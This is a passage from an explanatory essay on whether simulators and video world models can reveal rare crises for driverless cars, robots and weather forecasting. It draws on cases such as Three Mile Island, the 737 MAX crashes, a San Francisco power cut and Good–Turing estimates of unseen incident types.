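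Later recalls also involved hazards that any engineer could easily have described. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The difficulty with such hazards is finding the particular version that makes the software fail. A world model can help only if someone searches it for that version, as testers search other simulators.

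Wayve, a British rival of Waymo, presented a driving world model in *GAIA-2* (2025) for simulating both common and rare scenarios. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that tests in its successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results, and that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold. The lower rejection rate means that more of the generated tests are usable, but it doesn't show that they predict real failures. NVIDIA offers OmniDreams, a real-time world model for testing driving software in rare situations.

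Robotics researchers have compared simulation with reality more fully. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team, reports more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would record as a robot moved. They tested eight versions of the robot's policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the generated videos and on the real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

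The team also tested the policies in conditions they had not been trained on. They edited the first image of a scene, for example by adding a pink kitchen brush, generated the rest of the video, and set up the same scene with real objects. The simulator correctly predicted that the robot would fail least often when there were stray soft toys in the scene and most often when it had to pick up an unfamiliar object. Across the four kinds of change, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, although four is too few for that figure to prove much. The videos also suggested why the robot failed. When told to put the brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

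These results support using a video model to compare systems, but not to estimate how often they will fail. The objects were new to the robot's policy, but Veo had probably trained on many videos of brushes and toys, so the study provides less evidence about events that are also new to the video model.

### Physics in conditions the model has not seen

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) examined such events in a two-dimensional simulation, where they controlled exactly what the training data contained. They trained video models from scratch on up to three million clips of simple motion, such as a ball rolling at constant speed, then gave each model the first three frames of a new clip to continue. When the ball's size and speed were within the training ranges, the average error in its speed fell to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from the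 measuring method itself. Outside those ranges, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models reduced the error only within the training ranges.

Kang and colleagues trained one model only on slow and fast balls and then gave it a ball of medium speed. In the model's continuation, the ball's speed drifted toward one of the training speeds, although nothing in the scene pushed it. When they narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the model predicted the speeds in between correctly. They conclude that these models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general law. If a driving simulator made the same error, a car sliding faster than any in its training videos would slow to a speed found in those videos, and the simulated emergency would end better than a real one.

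The models handled new combinations much better than new values. In a second cartoon world, each clip contained four of eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, which makes 70 possible sets. Kang and colleagues kept ten sets for testing. After the largest model trained on six sets that together included every pair of types, people judged the motion implausible in 67% of its test clips. The figure fell to 18% with 30 training sets and 10% with 60. Seeing every pair was therefore not enough, but seeing a wide variety of combinations helped greatly. Even with 60 training sets, the model produced implausible motion about five times as often for new sets as for familiar ones.

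Those models were small and trained only on cartoons, so the numbers don't carry over to Genie 3, but similar limits have appeared since. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, when asked for sizes beyond that range, could produce only those slightly outside it.

Even a broadly pretrained video model can get the physics of an unfamiliar scene wrong. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) compares an adapted version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's pretrained video model, with the researchers' own learned simulator, which tracks objects in three dimensions. When the researchers removed the ground from a scene, objects in the Cosmos videos often stayed suspended in the air. The simulator still produced consistent motion, although it had never trained without the ground either.

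The best evidence against a general limit comes from puzzles. *ViDecide* (2026) describes video models trained to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with up to three boxes and then tested with four or five. They were also tested on a path-drawing puzzle with a larger board than any in training. Models that generate all the frames together solved almost none of these larger puzzles, while models that generate one frame after another solved 32% to 51%, and 38% to 74% after extra training on their own videos. How a model generates video can therefore matter a great deal. But success at puzzles may not extend to crashes, because a bigger puzzle needs more of the same moves, while a faster skid needs a motion that the model has never produced.

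Recent tests of commercial-style video generators measure physics more directly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) sets 40 controlled tasks, from refraction to magnetic damping, and reports that smooth, consistent videos often did not score well on the physical measurements. The eight models it tested also varied widely between tasks. *PhyGround* (2026) scores 13 physical laws separately because an overall score can hide a failure on one of them. For example, a model that renders shadows well but fluids badly would be unsuitable for simulating floods.

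Google DeepMind released a successor in October 2026, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes its physics as advanced. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists limitations that include objects drifting or changing over time and sessions lasting only a few minutes. It also describes complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem. This limitation matters for traffic emergencies, in which many drivers react to each other at once.

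Controlling a simulation with text also makes it harder to tell what the model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the cause may be learned physics or just a prompt that said it would fall. In one Genie 4 demonstration, a language model plans a robot's task and sends the steps as captions to the simulator while it runs. If a caption says that the robot picks up the glass, a video of it doing so is weak evidence that a real robot could.

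### Turning crash reports into scenarios

A language model can specify what should happen in a scene while another program simulates the physics. The Google DeepMind robotics team used a language model to select dangerous situations for its robot. A scene qualified only if it contained a hazard and the robot needed both the image and the instruction to recognize the danger. For example, a scene with the instruction "Pick up the bottle" qualifies if one of several bottles on the table is unsafe to handle. The team simulated the scenes in Veo, found unsafe behavior and reproduced examples of it on a real robot.

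*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) builds test scenarios from reports of real crashes. American companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles to NHTSA, with details in fixed categories and a short written narrative. The categories supply a scenario template, such as an intersection with no roadworks where the automated car goes straight and the other vehicle turns left. A language model then removes irrelevant details from the narrative, and a second step turns it into settings for a driving simulator, such as speeds and starting distances. After a trial run, a third step adjusts the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

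Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 crash records and dropped those with redacted narratives, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because the simulator could easily reproduce these movements. Other movements, such as backing up, were harder to reproduce, and some records listed the movement as unknown. This second filter removed 88% of the remaining records and left 235 crashes. Of these, 91% happened at intersections and one happened in a traffic circle. The 235 crashes covered 14 of the 25 templates that the simulator allowed.

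The language model also changed some of the crashes that remained. Many records describe a human driver running into the back of an automated car, which is little use for testing the automated car's decisions, so the model replaced these with plausible alternatives. It also had information about which behaviors the simulator offered for the other vehicle, including sudden braking and accelerating before braking. Several of the rewritten narratives feature a car that speeds up and then brakes abruptly, so the scenarios are based partly on real crashes and partly on the simulator's options. In one case the source records contained no useful information about the incident, and the model invented a collision with a car that ran a red light.

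Parashar and Fan grouped the crashes into 20 clusters and generated one scenario for each. Seventeen scenarios matched their templates completely. They tested a simple textbook driving program, which crashed in four of the scenarios before any adjustment. All four contained a work zone, including one that the language model had added by mistake. Only 9 of the 235 crashes had happened in work zones, so a random sample of 20 records would probably have included at most one of them. The program reacted less to traffic cones than to vehicles, and it often hit the cones.

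That is a useful result from so few tests, though a textbook program is much easier to defeat than a commercial one. The result also shows that old crash records can direct attention to combinations of conditions that have already caused trouble, while the language model saves engineers the work of translating each record. For the 11 templates without a recorded crash, Parashar and Fan suggest having language models write fictional crash reports, but they have not yet tried this.

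### Programs that invent environments

Some algorithms keep producing new environments without a person listing the scenarios. One of the best known is POET, from *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019). Its environments are obstacle courses, each with its own simulated two-legged walker in training. The program begins with flat ground. From time to time it copies a course, makes small random changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and tests existing walkers on the result. It rejects the new course if they score very badly, because they would learn nothing there, or if they already do very well. Among the remaining new courses, it prefers those least like earlier ones. If a walker from one course does better on another course than the walker training there, it replaces that walker.

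POET's walkers learned to cross courses that the same training method could not solve when it started on them directly. The program generated the courses itself, but only by varying the obstacles that Wang and colleagues had specified, which were gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. It could not add other kinds, such as ice or a locked door.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replaced POET's score limits with a different test of difficulty in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their method, one network designs mazes and two others try to solve them. The designer's reward is the second solver's score minus the first solver's, an estimate of how much better the first could have done. The reward is 0 if a maze has no way out, because both solvers score 0, and also if it is so easy that both score 90. If the second solver scores 80 and the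 first 10, the reward is 70. Impossible environments therefore don't distort the reward, although they do in worst-case training. The designer is still limited to placing walls, the goal and the starting point.

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes much of this restriction by having a language model write the environments as computer programs. The model receives descriptions of tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed to learn, proposes a new task, and writes the code for the environment and for recognizing success. In a separate query, a language model compares the new task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot then trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive that guides the next proposal.

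Because the environment is code, the model can add a rule that no user listed, such as a door that opens when the robot presses a button. The robot's body, the physics engine and the language model that judges what is interesting all stay fixed. Developers use a language model for this because a simple novelty formula can reward endless trivial changes, like moving a block by a centimeter. But the model's judgments of what is interesting are based on human writing, and a scenario can be interesting and difficult without being possible in the real world. Testers who want realistic emergencies have to add that requirement separately.

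### What pretraining adds and what people still supply

Pretraining brings in information that designers lack. Waymo's engineers don't need to know how an elephant crosses a road, because the training videos cover far more than the company's own driving and include elephants. Similarly, a language model can use an electricity company's published report on how a blackout spreads to write a scenario for a carmaker that has never read the report.

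A world model supplies the details of a requested event, but a person still has to choose the event, as someone at Waymo did in asking for an elephant. That person may also have to specify a lot. Some of the prompts that Google DeepMind shows beside its Genie 4 demonstrations run to hundreds of words, and one for a pair of axolotls ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!"

A language model could write the requests, as OMNI-EPIC does for its robot. It would draw its ideas from disasters that people have already recorded or imagined, but it could combine elements of them in new ways. Waymo's demonstrations include a tropical street covered in snow, which few drivers have seen, and a program could propose thousands of stranger combinations. Deciding which of them are possible and what would happen in them is harder. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a video model can't be fully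 relied on for either, so a generated video of such an event is better treated as a hypothesis, which an engineer can check with a physical simulator or on a test track.

In the crash-record study, though, the main limit was the simulator rather than a lack of ideas, because the records described far more kinds of crash than it could easily reproduce. A world model could probably generate a car backing out of a driveway into traffic, a scenario Parashar and Fan had to leave out. But whether the cars touch can depend on a few centimeters, and Kang and colleagues found that even in their simple cartoons, a one-pixel difference could make a plausible-looking outcome wrong.

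## Whether a simulator can contain a crisis its designers did not imagine

Algorithms that invent training environments, such as OMNI-EPIC, can produce situations their designers did not request, but they still run on rules that people wrote. Philosophers of science disagree about how much such a program can reveal beyond what its designers already knew. Their arguments concern simulation in general, but three real emergencies provide test cases: the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

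### Simulations as long arguments

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, recognize only two ways a simulation could give knowledge of the world. It could discover something new by observation or experiment, or it could infer something from what is already known. A simulator has no contact with the flood or crash it depicts, so they conclude that it works by inference. On their view, a simulation is a very long argument whose premises are the program's rules and starting conditions, and a person could in principle check every step.

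Random draws don't bring anything into a simulation from outside, even if they come from a physical object such as a roulette wheel. The simulation needs only numbers with a known distribution, so replacing the wheel with software makes no difference to the result. Beisbart and Norton give the example of adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Someone who draws 10,000 of them at random and scales up the total will probably be within 1.15% of the right answer. The draws save work, but the answer was fixed before anyone drew a number. Similarly, simulating a million floods shows in more detail what the simulator's assumptions imply, but not whether those assumptions are true.

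Beisbart and Norton accept that a simulation can teach people something new, because they often don't know what their own assumptions imply. But no run will include a cause that those assumptions leave out.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes this account. It accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but argues that people use and learn from them differently. It calls them surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system. That may better describe what engineers do when they change a setting and watch the result. But it doesn't help with missing causes, because the engineers are still observing only the simulated system.

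Morgan (2005) argues in *Experiments versus models* that both models and experiments can surprise a researcher, but only an experiment can confound one, by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain. The researcher can trace even an unexpected result from a model back to what went into it. An experiment uses a part of the real world, which may contain things the researcher knows nothing about.

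Morgan's main example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in 1948. Chamberlin gave students cards with price limits taken from a model of supply and demand, then let them bargain. They traded more than the theory predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend toward equilibrium. If the rules had forced the students to trade as the theory predicted, they would have produced the predicted prices and Chamberlin would have learned nothing. Morgan warns that an experiment can lose its advantage in this way if it leaves participants too little freedom.

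Many simulator tests of AI systems are partly models and partly experiments. The traffic around a simulated car is a model, but the driving software is often the real product, with flaws its developers don't know about. Such a test can reveal software behavior that the engineers can't explain from what they already know, as the ACAS X search could because it ran the real collision-avoidance software. The simulated traffic can also behave in ways they didn't expect, but only as a result of the rules and data built into the model.

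### What known rules can produce

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, replies that simulations can surprise researchers much more deeply than Morgan allows. Researchers can know a model's starting state and all its rules without knowing what it will do later, and they run it to find out. Teams write many large models, so there may be no one person who knows all the rules.

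One of Parke's examples comes from Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that did better than before. But the population kept adapting. The digital organisms had evolved a way to detect the test environment's inputs and performed worse when they received those inputs, so they were not removed. Nobody had expected this behavior or written it into the program, but it followed from the program's rules.

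Sugarscape is a simpler case, in which agents move around a grid, look for the nearest cell with the most sugar, and consume the sugar. These rules lead to migrations and an unequal distribution of wealth. People had seen both in real societies, so the surprise was that such simple rules were enough to produce them.

Parke also distinguishes unexpected behavior from hidden mechanisms, which were in the system all along. When Barbara McClintock studied the patterns on maize, she discovered that genes can move around on a chromosome. A simulated maize plant programmed with fixed genes would never have revealed this. Parke argues that simulations can still contain hidden mechanisms of a sort, as Sugarscape does at the level of the whole population. But she concedes that studying real material is arguably much better for uncovering mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals.

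Parke's reply is convincing about behavior, and it is compatible with Beisbart and Norton's argument because theirs is about where a simulation's information comes from, while Parke's is about what its designers can foresee. A simulator can produce a crisis its designers didn't imagine, but only if they included the crisis's ingredients and how those ingredients affect each other.

Many disasters are new combinations of familiar elements. A system with 100 parts that can each fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. No engineer could think through them all, but a program that takes one second per run could try every set of three in less than two days. Some of the results would probably surprise everyone involved. The program would still miss the failure of any part nobody had listed, and any interaction the simulator does not compute.

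### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room misled the operators into thinking it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

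The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system contained. As water escaped and the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they sharply reduced the flow from the emergency pumps. Without enough water to cool it, about half of the reactor's core melted.

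The operators at Three Mile Island had practiced on a simulator that belonged to Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, found that this simulator could not reproduce the pattern that misled the operators, in which the pressurizer level rose while the pressure in the cooling system fell.

For that simulator, the accident was a new mechanism, because steam forming in the cooling system could not raise the water level at any setting. For a simulator with full equations for boiling water, it would have been a new combination of a stuck valve, a misleading light and operators who reduced the flow. Running such a simulator with the valve open could have produced the rising level even if its programmers had never thought of it, which supports Parke's reply.

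The accident was hardly new to the industry as a whole. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same company. The level rose there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. But that reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The operators at Three Mile Island had not received the warning when their own valve stuck. For anyone who knew about Davis-Besse, the main difference was the value of one variable, the reactor's power.

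After the accident, engineers in Idaho reproduced its main trends in Semiscale, a scaled-down cooling system with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The water dropped below the top of the heaters, which began to overheat, while the pressurizer stayed full. Morgan's point about materials applies here, because real water boils whether or not anyone has thought to include boiling, so a physical test can reveal an effect that a programmer would have left out. But a physical test would have revealed the danger before the accident only if someone had chosen to leave the valve open.

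### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS responded by repeatedly moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing had tested this kind of failure in a simulator while developing the aircraft. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the testers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have and assessed how the pilots responded, but they did not simulate the sensor error that could activate MCAS. In the accidents, that error also triggered the stall warning that shakes the pilots' control columns, along with warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the important problem among several alarms that were absent from the simulator tests.

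Pilots knew each alarm that sounded in the accidents, and Boeing had simulated the stabilizer movement, but its test had not combined them. The testers could have produced the combination without foreseeing it by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator with the aircraft's real software. The software would then have produced the alarms along with the movement. Because they simulated the movement and not its cause, the test included only the consequences they already had in mind.

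That test used real pilots, so it was partly an experiment and could have confounded Boeing's expectations of how pilots behave. But because the other alarms were missing, the pilots had little opportunity to respond wrongly. Morgan warns of a similar problem in experiments that constrain their participants too tightly.

The simulators that airlines used for training had a different flaw. Pilots can switch off the stabilizer's electric motor and move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster. In May 2019 Boeing said it had corrected the software of the 737 MAX training simulators, and *The New York Times* reported that the simulators had understated the force needed to turn the wheel at high speed. The simulators already included the wheel, and only the value of this force was wrong, at speeds like those in the second crash.

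MCAS was also new to the pilots in the first crash, because their manuals did not explain it, but its designers knew it existed. Pilots may therefore be unable to imagine a crisis even when the manufacturer has records of every part of it.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had clearly foreseen that traffic signals might go dark and that a car might need a human to confirm that it could cross. It says it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked during smaller outages. After the citywide outage, it began updating them to suit its current fleet size. Waymo does not say whether anyone had simulated such an outage, but the need for this update suggests that it had not prepared for so many requests at once.

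Success in small outages could easily mislead. Suppose four human helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer eight a minute. In a small outage with three requests a minute, the cars hardly wait at all. If a larger outage slightly more than triples the requests, to ten a minute, and every rule stays the same, the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes.

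A simulator without a queue would need a new mechanism to produce the backlog. Waymo had already seen dark signals combined with requests for help in smaller outages, so for the company the backlog was mainly a difference in scale. But none of those outages had overloaded the helpers, so real experience was no better than a poor simulator at revealing the problem.

An engineer could have found the backlog without imagining a blackout. Just to work out how many helpers to employ, they could have added a queue to the simulator and increased the number of requests until the delays became unacceptable. However, the delayed cars also added to the congestion around them, which a queue alone would not show. The simulator would have to connect its model of the helpers to its model of the traffic, and different teams might well build those separately.

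### Responding to symptoms

Recognizing the symptoms of an emergency and having a safe response to them may be enough, even if the system didn't foresee the cause. Nuclear plants widely adopted this idea after Three Mile Island.

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly written for specific events. Operators had to work out what had gone wrong, such as a broken coolant pipe or a leak in a steam generator, and then follow the instructions for that event. If they misdiagnosed the event, they would follow the wrong instructions, and a combination of failures might not match any written procedure.

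After the accident, American regulators required plants to rewrite their procedures around symptoms and safety functions. The version for Westinghouse reactors has operators check six functions in order of priority:

1. whether the nuclear chain reaction has stopped
2. whether the core is being cooled
3. whether the heat has somewhere to go
4. whether the reactor vessel is at risk of cracking
5. whether the containment building is intact
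6. whether there is the right amount of coolant

If one of these functions is in danger, the operators act to restore it even if they don't know why it is failing. The plants still have procedures for particular events, for operators to use when they can identify the event.

The most important symptom at Three Mile Island was how close the coolant was to boiling. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. At 15 megapascals, roughly the normal pressure in such a reactor, it boils at about 342°C, so coolant at 300°C has a margin of 42 degrees. If the pressure drops to 8 megapascals, water boils at about 295°C and the margin is gone. The new rule is to keep adding water until the margin returns, even if the pressurizer looks full. This rule works for a stuck valve, a broken pipe, and many leaks that no one has thought of.

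A reactor core can be damaged in many ways, but nearly all of them involve a few quantities that operators can measure. For example, a core must overheat before it melts. Training can therefore cover a short list of symptoms instead of every possible cause. An unrealistic cause also does little harm in a simulated crisis if the symptoms and the effects of each response are realistic. Similarly, a driving simulator can simply vary how long human helpers take to reply, because the car can respond to a late answer whatever the reason for the delay.

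Each symptom is still informative only within a limited range. Once the coolant in a reactor is boiling, the margin stays near zero as the reactor continues to lose water, and it changes again only when the fuel is uncovered and heats the steam. Regulators therefore also required ways to measure the amount of coolant and the temperature at the top of the core.

### When the safe response is wrong or unavailable

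When the operators at Three Mile Island saw a high water level in the pressurizer, they reduced the flow of water, as their training required. They were already responding to a symptom, but the symptom no longer indicated the danger it usually did. Symptom-based procedures replaced this rule with a better one, which also came from people's understanding of how a reactor behaves. If that understanding is wrong in some unfamiliar condition, operators who follow the procedure perfectly can make the accident worse.

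Boeing relied on a similar idea for the 737 MAX. It assumed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, because a failure would look like a runaway stabilizer, for which they had a memorized procedure. But a classic runaway stabilizer moves continuously, while MCAS moved it for up to about nine seconds at a time, stopped when the pilots corrected it, and started again five seconds later. The symptom was hard to recognize, and the crew in the first crash never used the procedure. The crew in the second crash did switch off the stabilizer's electric motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand.

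The Fukushima accident of 2011 showed that instruments and pumps can fail at once. The tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators and many of its batteries, so operators lost most of their instruments and the power for their pumps. When they got a water gauge working again at the first reactor, it showed water above the fuel, although the fuel was already uncovered. Heat had boiled away water inside the gauge's piping, which made the reading too high. A procedure based on symptoms could not help the operators, because the reading was wrong and they had no working pumps.

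The usual safe response for a driverless car is to stop and get help. At its height, the San Francisco outage affected 130,000 customers. Fortune (2025) described videos from the outage that showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One stopped car is usually a small nuisance, but many can block roads that a city needs to keep open for emergency vehicles, so stopping is safe only if few cars do it at the same time. A single car could detect that the response to its own request for help was late, but not that hundreds of others might be waiting too.

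Waymo then paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This required working communications with the cars, enough space at the curb, and a decision by people who could see the whole fleet. A longer power cut could also have disabled mobile phone networks, and if heavy rain had flooded the streets at the same time, the curb could have been a bad place to park.

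Engineers can test for some of these failures without knowing what would cause them. In a simulator, they can remove each safe response in turn, for one car and then for the entire fleet, and see what the cars do next. They could make every human helper unreachable, for example, or block every parking space. But stopping in a lane will always appear safe in the simulator unless someone has added a vehicle that needs to get past, such as an ambulance.

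## Measuring what a set of scenarios leaves out

Engineers can estimate how much a simulator leaves out, even though nobody can list all the crises it lacks. They can count how often real incidents are of a kind the simulator doesn't include. They can also keep a known crisis out of a system's training and then test the system on it.

### Types that appear only once

Suppose a company has records of 2,000 real incidents with its driverless cars and sorts them into types, such as a truck cutting in or a traffic signal without power. Sixty of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses that number to predict how often future incidents will be of a type missing from the records:

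share of future incidents of unseen types ≈ types seen once / incidents = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

This works because each recorded incident can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the rest. Of the 2,000 incidents, 60 (3%) are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 1,999, so the next incident should be of a new type about 3% of the time.

The company still doesn't know what the new incidents will be, only how common they are. If its cars have one incident every 100,000 miles, they will have an incident of an unseen type about every 3.3 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would have about two of these a week.

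*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyzes the expected squared error of this estimate. The typical error is roughly √(types seen once + 2 × types seen twice) / incidents. If 25 types appear twice, the error is √110 / 2,000, or about half a percentage point, so the true share is probably between 2% and 4%.

A learning system usually needs more than one example of each type of incident. In the company's 2,000 incidents, 25 types appear exactly twice. If the company removes incidents one at a time, removing any of those 50 leaves one example of its type. About 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%, of future incidents should therefore be of types with only one example. Adding the 3% expected to be of types with no examples gives 5.5%.

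In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to any minimum number of examples. They report that about 95% of cases belong to types with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. However, they calculated these figures from plain sample frequencies instead of using the Good–Turing formula. A type with no examples has a sample frequency of zero, so the figures leave out unseen types.

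The result also depends on how finely the company divides its incidents into types. Narrower types make more incidents count as new, from none if "crash" is the only type to all of them if every detail counts. In one set of motion data, Pal and colleagues found 14 types when they sorted by activity alone, and 78 when they also considered the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman gives an example of how coarse types can mislead. A car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a company that sorts incidents by the objects involved would give them the same type and underestimate the share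 of unseen types. A sensible rule is to give two incidents the same type only if a car that handles one would also handle the other.

### Real incidents in a stable world

The company has to apply the formula to real incidents. If it uses simulated ones, the formula estimates how much of the simulator's future output will be new, which measures only how thoroughly engineers have explored the simulator. After a million runs, the estimate may be close to zero even if the simulator contains no ambulances.

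A simulator can also produce the right types of scenario in the wrong proportions. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared collisions generated by a program that searches for dangerous situations with collisions that companies had reported to California. Individual simulated collisions resembled real ones, but the two sets differed significantly in their mix of conditions, such as weather and lighting. The number of types that appear only once in a simulated set depends on the search program as well as on the roads.

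The formula also assumes that incidents are independent and that the conditions behind them stay the same. A company that expands to a snowier city or updates its software changes those conditions. Incidents can come in clusters. If one storm causes 40 incidents of a type new to the company, that type appears 40 times in the records and looks familiar, although it comes from a single event. The company could reduce this error by counting the storm as one incident.

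The estimate also doesn't cover severity. The unseen 3% could be mattresses on the road or collapsing bridges. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by its risk, but nobody knows the right weight for an unseen type.

### A heavy tail of surprises

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) argues that the number of types of rare problem determines how much a company gains from finding and fixing them. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests it for a billion miles. There could be 100 equally common types of surprise, or 100,000.

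| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | all, about ten times each | about 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share | about 0% | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Before the fixes, both cars have about 1,000 surprises on record, so their accident rates look the same. Engineers could use the Good–Turing estimate, which is not part of Koopman's argument, to find out which of the two cars theirs resembles before they spend years on fixes.

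Koopman puts a question mark beside the claim that the real world has such a heavy tail. The example also assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. A car that learns to stop for any large object in its lane has dealt with many kinds at once, so the second column is probably too pessimistic. But fixes can fail even for familiar problems. Koopman's later essay cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things, but probably not enough.

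### Forecasting cyclones without having seen strong ones

Good–Turing estimation leaves incidents out only in a calculation. Researchers can also remove a kind of crisis from a system's training data, retrain the system and test it on what they removed, as Geirhos and colleagues did with image noise.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained one version without any example in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly excludes every cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so to check whether any failure was due to having less data, they trained a second version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained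 a third version on all the data, and trained each version five times from different random starts.

The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures that fell below 970 hectopascals. The two versions trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. The version trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980. When its forecast started from a storm already below 988, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Similarly, the balls in Kang and colleagues' generated videos drifted back toward familiar speeds.

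Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because all three versions forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about equally well. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The version trained without strong storms predicted a much weaker hurricane, and its output gave no indication of the error.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin at a time. These versions did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms than the version with strong cyclones removed from every basin, and the one without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the fully trained version on three of 13 storms. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although many had equally low pressure. Different physical processes drive those storms, so the network seems to need examples with a similar mechanism, not just similar pressure. Sun and colleagues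 suggest adding strong storms from physical models to the training data, and storms like the one Hakim and Agrawal made might be suitable.

### Dubai's record rain

On April 16, 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 millimeters of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two AI models had forecast it. In the global weather record the study used, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometer square around the city reached 60 millimeters, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training period.

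Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted 55 millimeters five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese model, predicted less than 33 millimeters five days ahead but 44 one day ahead.

Sun and colleagues think this was translocation, their term for learning from similar storms in other regions, rather than the extrapolation that FourCastNet couldn't manage. They found many storms of the same type in the training data that had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. GraphCast's predictions for Dubai also responded to changes in its inputs from across much of the globe, so it could have learned from distant storms.

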